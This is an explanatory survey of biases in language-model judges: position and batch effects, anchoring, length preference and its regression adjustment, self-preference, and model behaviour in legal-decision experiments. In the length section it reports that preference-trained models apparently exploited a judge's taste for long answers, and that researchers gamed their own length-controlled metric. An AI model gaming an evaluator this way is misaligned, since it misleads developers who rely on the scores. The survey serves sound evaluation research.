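A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, but its prompt may still contain lists whose order should not matter. Xu and colleagues had six open-weight models score texts with five-point rubrics. They listed the five score options in ten different orders, so each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that was unaffected by position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time.

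On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

The order of criteria also affected scores. When a prompt asked for separate scores on qualities such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion within the list significantly changed its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference in a criterion's average score between positions was 0.80 points. Adding a criterion to the top of a rubric could therefore change the scores on all the others, even if their wording stays the same.

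Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers per prompt twice, once by average score over ten option orders and once by average score over ten runs in the usual order. The top candidate differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may reflect ties, since repeated runs at temperature zero give mostly whole-number scores and several candidates can share first place.

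An instruction to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Averaging over ten different orders worked better, improving agreement with human scores, mainly for the most biased judges. Three orders achieved 70% of that improvement, while ten runs in the same order achieved only 8%. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

### Several cases in one context

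To save money, developers often put many cases in one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. The judge processes the other cases and its own earlier verdicts before it writes a later verdict. A case's position in the prompt may therefore affect its outcome, as in the Israeli parole hearings.

Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured the effect in *Judged in Company*. They had five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge social-media comments for harm, grade pupils' short answers and rate reviews. Each task had 2,000 cases, which the researchers divided at random into batches of 25. They then shuffled all the cases into new batches and counted the decisions that changed. For the comments and pupils' answers, the results were:

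| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the prompt, but the server ran prompts one at a time | 0.5–2.1% |
| The labels of the cases or the wording of the instructions | 4.2–8.4% |
| The batches | 11–22% |

In one example, the model graded a pupil's answer "correct" on its own, "partial" in two batches and "correct" in a third. A human had marked the answer correct. The model assigned a probability of at least 85% to each of these verdicts, so its confidence did not show that the verdict was unstable. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of decisions. The main experiments did not include the large proprietary models, which could be more or less sensitive. Reviews were much easier to judge, and new batches changed only 3% to 4% of those decisions.

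A check of overall accuracy would probably have missed the problem. When the models judged the comments and pupils' answers in batches, a standard measure of agreement with human labels (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) changed by at most 0.033. Accuracy can stay the same even when many decisions change. Suppose a judge makes errors on 25% of cases in each of two sets of batches. No decisions differ if the errors fall on the same cases, but half differ if they fall on different cases.

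Small shifts in a judge's underlying score can also change many decisions. Under the researchers' statistical model, if the pass mark is at the median and the batch accounts for 1% of the variance in scores, new batches change 4.5% of decisions. At 10% of the variance, they change 14.4%. The proportion of changed decisions grows roughly with the square root of the batch's share of the variance, so cutting that share tenfold removes only about two-thirds of the changes.

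The order of the other cases mattered most, followed by the case's own place in the batch and then by which other cases were in the batch. When the researchers kept a case in place and reordered the others, 4% of decisions changed if the case was first, but 10% to 12% changed in the later positions they tested. The model writes its first verdict before any others, so the lower rate for first cases suggests that earlier verdicts influence later ones.

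Xie and Alanwar tested this directly by stopping the model just before it wrote a verdict and editing the preceding text. Replacing the earlier verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions. Replacing the other cases' texts but keeping the verdicts changed 9% to 26%. Hiding earlier verdicts would therefore not be enough to make the decisions independent.

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number on a later judgment. Rickard Stureborg and colleagues reported it in 2024 for models that scored several qualities of a text in one reply. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests it by giving the judge a random "prior score" for the text. A random number contains no information about quality, so any effect on the average score is an error. An intermediate condition mentions an earlier evaluation without giving a number, which separates the effect of the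 mention from that of the score. The paper concludes that prior scores compromise the judge's independence. All of its prior scores were below the pass mark of 4 out of 5, so the design cannot show whether high scores have a similar effect. The risk is greatest when a developer has a text revised and rescored in the same conversation.

### Separate calls and random orders

The simplest solution is to judge each case in a separate call. If the prompt contains only the instructions and one case, no other case can affect the verdict, except through the tiny rounding differences that other requests on the server can cause. The operator also has to turn off any memory of earlier calls and avoid adding recent decisions to the instructions.

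Judging each case in a separate call need not cost much more than batching, because many providers charge less for instructions they have already processed. Suppose the instructions are 2,000 tokens long, each case is 300, and the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated instructions. A separate call then costs as much as 200 + 300 = 500 ordinary input tokens. In a batch of 25 with the instructions charged at full price, each case costs 2,000/25 + 300 = 380. Without the discount, a separate call would cost 2,300.

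Judging each item in a separate call makes the verdicts independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Xie and Alanwar had each model judge every comment and pupil's answer in 15 different random batches. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when the majority verdict across batches differed from the verdict given in a separate call, the majority verdict matched the human label more often.

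Order can still matter within a single case. In *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o combined several reviews of a paper into one recommendation. The first review had a weight of 0.255, compared with 0.193 in human committees' decisions. In a legal dispute, a model might similarly give extra weight to whichever party's submission came first, and a tester would have to swap the submissions to find out.

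Sometimes cases have to share a context, for example when a judge must rank a group of applicants. The tester should then fix the list of cases in advance and randomize their order for each run, to avoid the design faults of the parole study.

With only a few cases, a planned set of orders can be better than a random one. Simple rotation (PQRS, QRSP, RSPQ, SPQR) puts every case in every position, but Q comes directly after P in three of the four runs. If a harsh verdict on P affects the next case, Q suffers far more than the others. The following set avoids this:

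| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| 4 | S | P | R | Q |

Each case appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once.

With larger numbers of cases, the tester should also draw new batches for each run, since reordering a batch cannot remove the effect of which cases are in it. Xie and Alanwar judged each batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict. Between two sets of batches, these majority verdicts still changed 52% to 60% as often as verdicts from a single order did.

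## Longer answers and the judge's own answers

A tester can swap the positions of two answers without changing their wording, but length and authorship are harder to isolate. Lengthening an answer means adding words, which may make it better or worse, and two models' answers to the same question also differ in accuracy, style and detail. A judge that favours long answers, or its own, may therefore prefer them because they are better.

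### Adding words without content

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better than shorter ones. Zheng and colleagues made an early attempt to isolate it with a padding test, in which two of the three judges nearly always preferred an answer that gave the same list twice in different words. The judges always declared a tie between two identical answers, so they could at least recognise equal answers when the equality was obvious.

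The weakness of this test is that padding makes an answer worse. Most readers would rather have a list once than twice, so the original should win rather than tie. Choosing the padded answer is clearly a mistake, but rejecting it doesn't rule out a bias toward length, because a stronger penalty for repetition could outweigh that bias. GPT-4, the third judge, seldom chose the padded answer, which shows that it usually detected the repetition. It might have done worse with an answer that was merely wordy.

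Newer padding tests still find that some judges prefer longer answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, padded answers with a fixed string of harmless, generic text. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The verbosity-bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax M2 models. Some of the small model's score may reflect instability rather than a preference for length. It chose the better answer only 46% of the time, slightly below chance, and a judge that is close to guessing may change its verdict after any edit.

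Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, an audit that shares its title with the study of position bias by Lin Shi and colleagues, used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. Soumik wrote the pairs so that the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
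|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Sonnet's score means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance, but they could still overstate the bias, because it is hard to nearly triple the length of an answer without adding a useful explanation.

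Soumik also cut off 25 answers partway and asked the judges to compare them with the complete versions. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This shows that GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 do reward length when the extra text matters. It reveals little about the other three, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also get every pair right.

### Adjusting for length with a regression

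In early 2024, a model could raise its score on the leaderboard of AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks in Ayyagari's study of repeated runs, simply by writing longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo served as both the judge and the baseline. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when researchers told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

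Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. Because the baseline never changes, its own terms can be folded into the contestant's, which leaves:

log-odds that the contestant wins = θ + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ · γ

- θ is the contestant's general strength relative to the baseline.
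- Δ is the contestant's length minus the baseline's on this instruction, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences.
- φ is the strength of the link between length and winning for this contestant.
- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects the contestant's chances.

With the tanh function, each further increase in length has a smaller effect. The function is 0 when the lengths are equal, 0.76 when the contestant's answer is one standard deviation longer, and 0.96 at two standard deviations, and it never reaches 1. The researchers estimated γ once, from all the contestants together, and then fitted θ, φ and ψ for each contestant separately, so that adding a contestant to the leaderboard would not change the other contestants' scores.

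To adjust for length, they set Δ to zero. Suppose a contestant has θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and on an instruction with γ = 0 its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression gives

−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, or a 55% chance of winning.

Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these adjusted chances over all 805 instructions.

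After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. The win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2% for an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, and the model moved up 20 places in the ranking. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

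The adjustment applies only to the aggregate and, as Ayyagari points out, leaves every individual verdict unchanged. It can still change conclusions about models. Every judge in that study contradicted two expected orderings, but only one of those results depended on length.

### When longer answers are better

If good answers are longer because they contain more, controlling for length removes real differences in quality. Suppose a contestant answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, its answers are as long as the baseline's, and it wins half. On the other 50, it adds a useful example that makes its answers longer, and it wins 80%. The judge ignores length and rewards only the examples, so the overall win rate of 65% reflects real quality. But because the longer answers win more often, φ accounts for the whole advantage in the regression, and the adjusted win rate is 50%.

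If the extra text had been padding and the judge had simply liked length, the lengths and verdicts would have been the same, and 50% would have been the right answer. Data on lengths and verdicts alone cannot show which explanation is true, however much is collected. Content is a confounder, as legal representation may have been in the parole hearings. A regression can measure how much verdicts vary with length, but calling that variation a bias assumes that the extra length added nothing of value.

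Dubois and colleagues produced an extreme case when they tried to cheat their own measure. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers won only 3.7% of comparisons, but their adjusted win rate was 25.9%. The shortened answers lost because their content was missing, but the regression linked the losses to length and so predicted that the same system would do well at full length. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate.

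The best evidence for the adjustment is that it brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. If the judge's preference for length had mostly tracked quality, removing it should have moved the ranking away from people's votes. But Arena voters may also favor long answers, in which case the improvement shows only that GPT-4 Turbo favored them more than the voters did. The evidence also comes from one set of models at one time. Open models that developers had trained on human preferences lost the most places, and Dubois and colleagues suspect that these models had exploited the judge's preference for length. Length may be a better guide to quality when answers haven't been tailored to please the judge.

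The remaining effect of length is also hard to interpret. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) had a model write to different target lengths, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The paper takes this as a sign that developers can still manipulate the score, but some lengths may have produced better answers. The results for Claude 2.1 in the study by Dubois and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. After the adjustment, the model scored 30.3% with detailed answers and 18.2% with concise ones. The regression may have corrected too little, or the instruction to be concise may have led Claude to leave out useful content.

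Padding tests tend to understate a judge's preference for longer answers, because the judge may also penalise the repetition, while regressions tend to overstate it when longer answers are better. A judge that fails a padding test very probably has a real length bias if its verdicts on ordinary answers are also strongly linked to length. If only the regression finds an effect, the longer answers may just be better.

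### Is a preference for length an error?

People also choose longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the MT-Bench verdicts published by Zheng and colleagues and found that answer length correlated strongly with winning, whether the judge was a human expert or GPT-4.

This finding makes it harder to interpret the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues reported for 21 judges, because they also used MT-Bench. If the experts chose longer answers more often, judges that agreed with them should have done so too, and all 21 judges matched the experts' choices in 79% to 85% of the comparisons that had a human winner. The two analyses may have calculated the relationship differently, for instance one across models and the other across single comparisons. But even a fair judge would not be expected to show a correlation of almost exactly zero, so the result is weak evidence that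 newer judges ignore length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length preference in three of the four judges it studied, and the paper suggests that differences in training may explain the exception, Skywork. Together with Soumik's results, this suggests that length preference varies a good deal between judges and that developers have to measure it for the judge they use.

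The preference for longer answers is arguably an error, because a model can write longer answers without having more knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with longer answers and 22.9% with shorter ones, though its knowledge was the same. Long answers also take more time to read, and a developer who trains a model on verdicts that favor them will get a wordier model.

However, a longer answer may include a caveat or an example that the reader would otherwise have had to ask for. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the expected length is ill-defined for many questions. "How do vaccines work?" could call for two sentences or two pages, so a judge can prefer two pages without misreading the question.

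Much of this disagreement is about the standard. If a judge's task is to predict what people will like, a preference for length is an error only to the extent that it exceeds people's own. If the task is to assess correctness, the preference is an error even when people share it. Soumik measured such an excess for formatting. On 30 pairs with the same content, two human annotators preferred the version with headings, lists and similar markup 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The same comparison would work for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes another solution, which is to state the desired length in the question so that answers can be judged against it.

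### Judges that favour their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output. Zheng and colleagues looked for it by comparing the win rates that model judges and human raters gave each model. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data, so the researchers drew no conclusion. They added that a controlled experiment is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

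Some judges also give every contestant higher scores. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 45.5% with Mistral Large as judge. The three other contestants also did better under Mistral Large, by 7 points on average, so only about 6 points of its 13-point gain are specific to its own answers. Mistral Large still ranked itself below GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

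Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and compared their own summaries with those by the other models and by people, with each pair shown in both orders. All three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

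The study did not control for the quality of the summaries, as its authors acknowledged, but they offered an indirect argument. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, the two figures add up to 130%, so the judges cannot both be right. Sums above 100% did occur, which shows that at least one judge was wrong by any common standard, but not that authorship was the reason. For example, a model that considers short summaries better will write short ones and also prefer short ones by others.

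### Deserved and undeserved preference

Questions with checkable answers allow researchers to remove deserved preference from the measurement. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven open-weight judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. For the main measures, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and calculated two rates:

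- the legitimate share: of all the times the judge chose its own answer, how often that answer was correct
- the harmful rate: of all the times the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, how often the judge still chose its own

On the mathematics problems, the legitimate share for Qwen2.5 72B was 97%, but its harmful rate was 86%. Both can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that in 100 pairs the judge's own answer is correct in 95 and wrong in 5. If it chooses its own answer in 93 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, then 93 of those 97 choices are legitimate (96%), yet it also chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong. The legitimate share matters more for a leaderboard, while the harmful rate matters more to a developer who wants a model to catch its own errors.

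Across the 11 judges, those that solved more problems also judged more accurately. They also tended to have higher harmful rates, most clearly in mathematics and on the factual questions. Chen and colleagues describe this as overconfidence.

However, the harmful rate can count ordinary mistakes as self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong probably lacks the knowledge to answer it, so it may fail to identify the correct answer, whoever wrote it. If it picked at random between the two answers, it would choose its own wrong one half the time without favouring itself.

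Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, while the correct answer stayed the same:

self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

They reran the experiments of four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. A few of the results show how much the control matters (the third column follows from the other two):

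| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. GPT-4 was less likely to choose an inferior summary of its own than one from another source, which is striking because the test used one of the two news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used. This result is less secure than the results for mathematics because it depends on GPT-5's labels for which summaries were inferior.

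Self-preference matters more than a reader might conclude from the remaining 10.4%. A judge that guessed would have scored 50% on the earlier measure, and the average combines judges that favoured themselves with judges that did the opposite. For the two large models in the table, the gap of about 20 points is substantial, although it rests on only 50 to 58 questions each. Larger models again tended to show more self-preference.

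A judge may repeat its own mistake when it rereads the question, while another model's mistake may be different and easier to spot. To address this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that gave the same wrong result as the judge's. The findings were similar but less precise. This design can show that a judge favours its own wrong answers over comparable ones from other models, but not that it recognises them as its own, because it may just prefer a certain style of argument. The design also requires questions for which somebody knows the better answer.

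The control also weakens the case for having judges reason step by step before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that this lowered harmful rates, which fell furthest in models trained to reason at length. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models often favoured themselves more when they reasoned this way. Reasoning may mainly help a judge work out the right answer, which reduces mistakes of every kind.

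### False author labels

Panickssery and colleagues told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped, without changing the text. In one of two collections of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labeled with its own name, even when the label was wrong. Swapping the names made no clear difference for these two models in the other collection, or for Llama 2 in either.

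Models' real names carry reputations, which complicates such tests. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Muskan Saraf and others in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. This made Claude seem to favour itself and Gemini seem to underrate itself. Chae and colleagues used no names, only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

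They also ran a test in which the models wrote no prose of their own. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality and three other qualities. Each model still had recognisable habits, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

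Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than others', and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. An analysis of all ten judges that let the effect differ between them also found no significant average self-preference. However, it found large differences between judges, of around half a point, so some may still favor their own selections.

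For the label test, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with others that it had rated almost equally without labels. They then showed every selection under both labels:

| | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.4 points, while the true source had almost no effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them scored selections labelled as their own higher than they had without labels, and scored the rest lower.

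A second experiment used research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. The label therefore does more than make a judge lenient, but nobody has explained why it lowers feasibility scores.

A false label tests how a judge responds to a claim about authorship. Since the text stays the same, quality cannot explain the result. The test does not show whether a judge favours its own work when that work is unlabelled, as is usual on a leaderboard that hides contestants' names. A model might still recognise its own way of writing, or simply prefer it. The unlabelled half of the study by Chae and colleagues does not test this either, because the selections contained none of the models' own prose.

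The label effect matters most when a model revises its own draft, because the conversation marks the draft as the model's own. A developer can avoid this by submitting the draft in a separate call, without saying who wrote it. Using a different model as judge is a stronger safeguard, but may not be enough if the two models are closely related. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of preference for models from the judge's own family, cites earlier findings that judges also favour models that behave like them.

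## Language models deciding legal cases

The defendant's likeability, sex and wealth should not change the verdict in a legal case, and neither should the order in which the evidence appears. Researchers test whether these features affect a model's verdict much as they test for the effect of answer position, by changing one feature of the case file and asking for another verdict. The results are harder to interpret than those for answer position, because lawyers disagree about how far a judge should look beyond the rules. For example, they may disagree about whether a judge who ignores a defendant's circumstances is impartial or rigid.

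### Precedent and sympathy in human judges

The design comes from an experiment on US federal judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave each judge 55 minutes to decide a real war crimes appeal, with invented briefs about one easily understood point of law. A precedent (an earlier decision on the same point) either supported the lower court's ruling or went against it, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways. Each judge saw one of the four combinations, so Spamann and Klöhn could separate the effect of the precedent from the effect of the defendant.

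The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The share of judges who upheld the ruling differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's character, so someone who read only the opinions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both factors.

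The experiment was small, with 32 judges according to the working paper by Spamann and Klöhn. That is about 16 for each defendant, which implies a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. The effect of sympathy was statistically significant, but it could be far smaller than 45 points. The precedent was also deliberately weak.

In a later experiment, *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), 299 judges from seven countries decided an international criminal appeal. The effect of precedent was again barely detectable, and the estimated effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant was larger. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy for either side mattered. Judges responded weakly to the law in all three experiments, but whether sympathy sways them seems to depend on the case.

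### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model did the opposite of the judges, following precedent closely and showing no response to sympathy. It behaved much more like the 91 students from elite US law schools who had decided the same appeal for Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

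Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another version told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but described them as legally irrelevant. The language model Claude drafted a summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which the two researchers lightly edited. The summary attributes this formalism (strict adherence to legal rules) to GPT-4o's architecture, but a few failed prompts on one model cannot establish that. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) found that similar prompts made GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash somewhat less formalist, though the models remained far more rigid than people.

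A second replication used a dispute in which the judge first had to decide which state's law applied. In Klerman and Spamann's accident case, the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, and the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, describes a choice-of-law test of this kind. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes.

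That is a strong result where the law is a fixed rule. Decisions are harder to score where the law is a standard, such as an instruction to apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. A standard leaves the judge some choice, so a departure from the expected answer may be an error or a proper use of that choice.

Each of these experiments also uses several versions of a single dispute. More runs of GPT-4o would give a more precise estimate of how it treats that dispute, but no information about how it treats others. Suppose sympathy has no effect on a model in half of all appeals and changes its chance of upholding the ruling by 20 points in the other half. The average effect is 10 points, but a test on one appeal will find either 0 or 20, even with a million runs. The human experiments share this weakness, but they sampled many judges, whereas repeated runs of GPT-4o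 are closer to one judge deciding the same appeal repeatedly.

### Impartiality or a lack of discretion

Posner and Saran did not consider GPT-4o's formalism an advantage. They argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *Cyber-U*). They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students has to conclude that they are also better judges than GPT-4o.

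The comparison with students proves less than it seems to, because experienced judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. If the judges in the war crimes case were tempering the law with justice, it is odd that none of them said so. Their leniency towards one defendant also made the other fare worse because of traits irrelevant to the legal question.

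Posner would probably reply that legal opinions seldom reveal what moved the judge. In the lecture he called this the "paradox of the official story", and pointed out that models learn from the official version. But judges can use discretion openly. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, says that when the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it", and may add a footnote explaining her objection or urge the higher court to reconsider.

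Katz and Zamir came closer to testing discretion. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared the three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a rule pointed one way and fairness the other. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice, while people weighed both. The models can evidently respond to fairness, but they apply only the standard named in the prompt.

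For some tasks, a court would want a model to ignore sympathy for the defendant. Whether a conviction was lawful, for example, should not depend on how likeable the defendant is. But in sentencing, many legal systems expect the judge to consider remorse or hardship. A model that ignored both irrelevant sympathy and legally relevant hardship would get a perfect score on a test that included only the former, so the tester needs cases of both kinds.

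The models' formalism may also vary with the material. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal, but Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents had little effect on the three models they tested, including GPT-4o.

### Twenty answers to the same legal question

A model that follows the rules can still be unpredictable when the rules do not settle the case. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 500 hard questions from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names to make the tested models less likely to recognise the case. The researchers then asked three models 20 times which party should win, using identical text and a temperature of zero.

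They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Such a question can have a split anywhere between 19–1 and 10–10. With a 19–1 split, 19 of the 190 possible pairs of runs disagree (10%), and with a 10–10 split, 100 do (53%). These limits give a range for the chance that two runs differ on a randomly chosen question:

| Model | Unstable questions | Chance that two runs differ |
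|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% |

The middle column depends on the number of runs. A model that departs from its usual choice of party 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.95²⁰). The questions were also unusually close, because federal judges had split over them and the researchers had told o1 to present both sides with equal strength. Ordinary disputes would probably produce fewer changes.

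A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one free speech case, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers to that question varied. A party who lost such a case would receive a competent explanation and have no way of knowing that another run would have justified the opposite result competently too. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to the conduct of James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his job after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

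The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated. The correlations in stability between models were only 0.12 to 0.18, so inconsistent answers from one model were a poor guide to whether another model's answers would be inconsistent. The correlations would probably be higher in a collection that included easy cases.

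GPT-4o agreed with the courts 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%, all close to chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme consider all three figures significantly different from 50%, with a margin of error of about 1 point. That margin treats each model's 10,000 answers as independent, but they are 20 answers to each of 500 questions. For a model that gave the same answer every time it was asked a given question, the correct margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or about 4.4 points. Claude's figure is therefore compatible with guessing, and the other two are borderline.

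In work from 2025, the American law professor Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each rephrased 2,000 times, and the answers varied with the phrasing. This is arguably more worrying for litigants than variation between identical runs, because a lawyer could look for the phrasing that favours a client. But to measure the effect of phrasing alone, a tester has to subtract the baseline flip rate, which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results suggest can be high. Five questions is also a very small sample, even with 2,000 versions of each.

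Differences between models can be larger than either kind of variation. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked models whether a party should break a contract when paying damages would cost less than performing it. On the same cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another did so every time. Telling a model to act as an attorney made some models recommend breach more often and others less often.

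### Changing the defendant in real case files

The largest test of irrelevant personal facts, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), uses 1,100 real criminal judgments from China and 65 attributes, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The attributes have 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 case files (1,100 × 161).

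In this counterfactual design, each file differs from another in one stated fact. For example, the researchers changed the defendant's sex from "male" to "female" and submitted each version separately. They left out crimes for which an attribute might be legally relevant, such as bribery when the attribute was the defendant's occupation. Sixteen models from several countries chose prison terms.

Hu and colleagues first measured inconsistency, or how often the answer changed when the attribute did. It averaged over 15% at temperature zero. They did not subtract a baseline flip rate from this figure, so some of these answers might have changed anyway.

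Their measure of bias is more informative because random changes tend to cancel out. For each attribute, they fitted

ln(months + 1) = α × (1 if the attribute has the new value, otherwise 0) + a constant for the original judgment + a remainder

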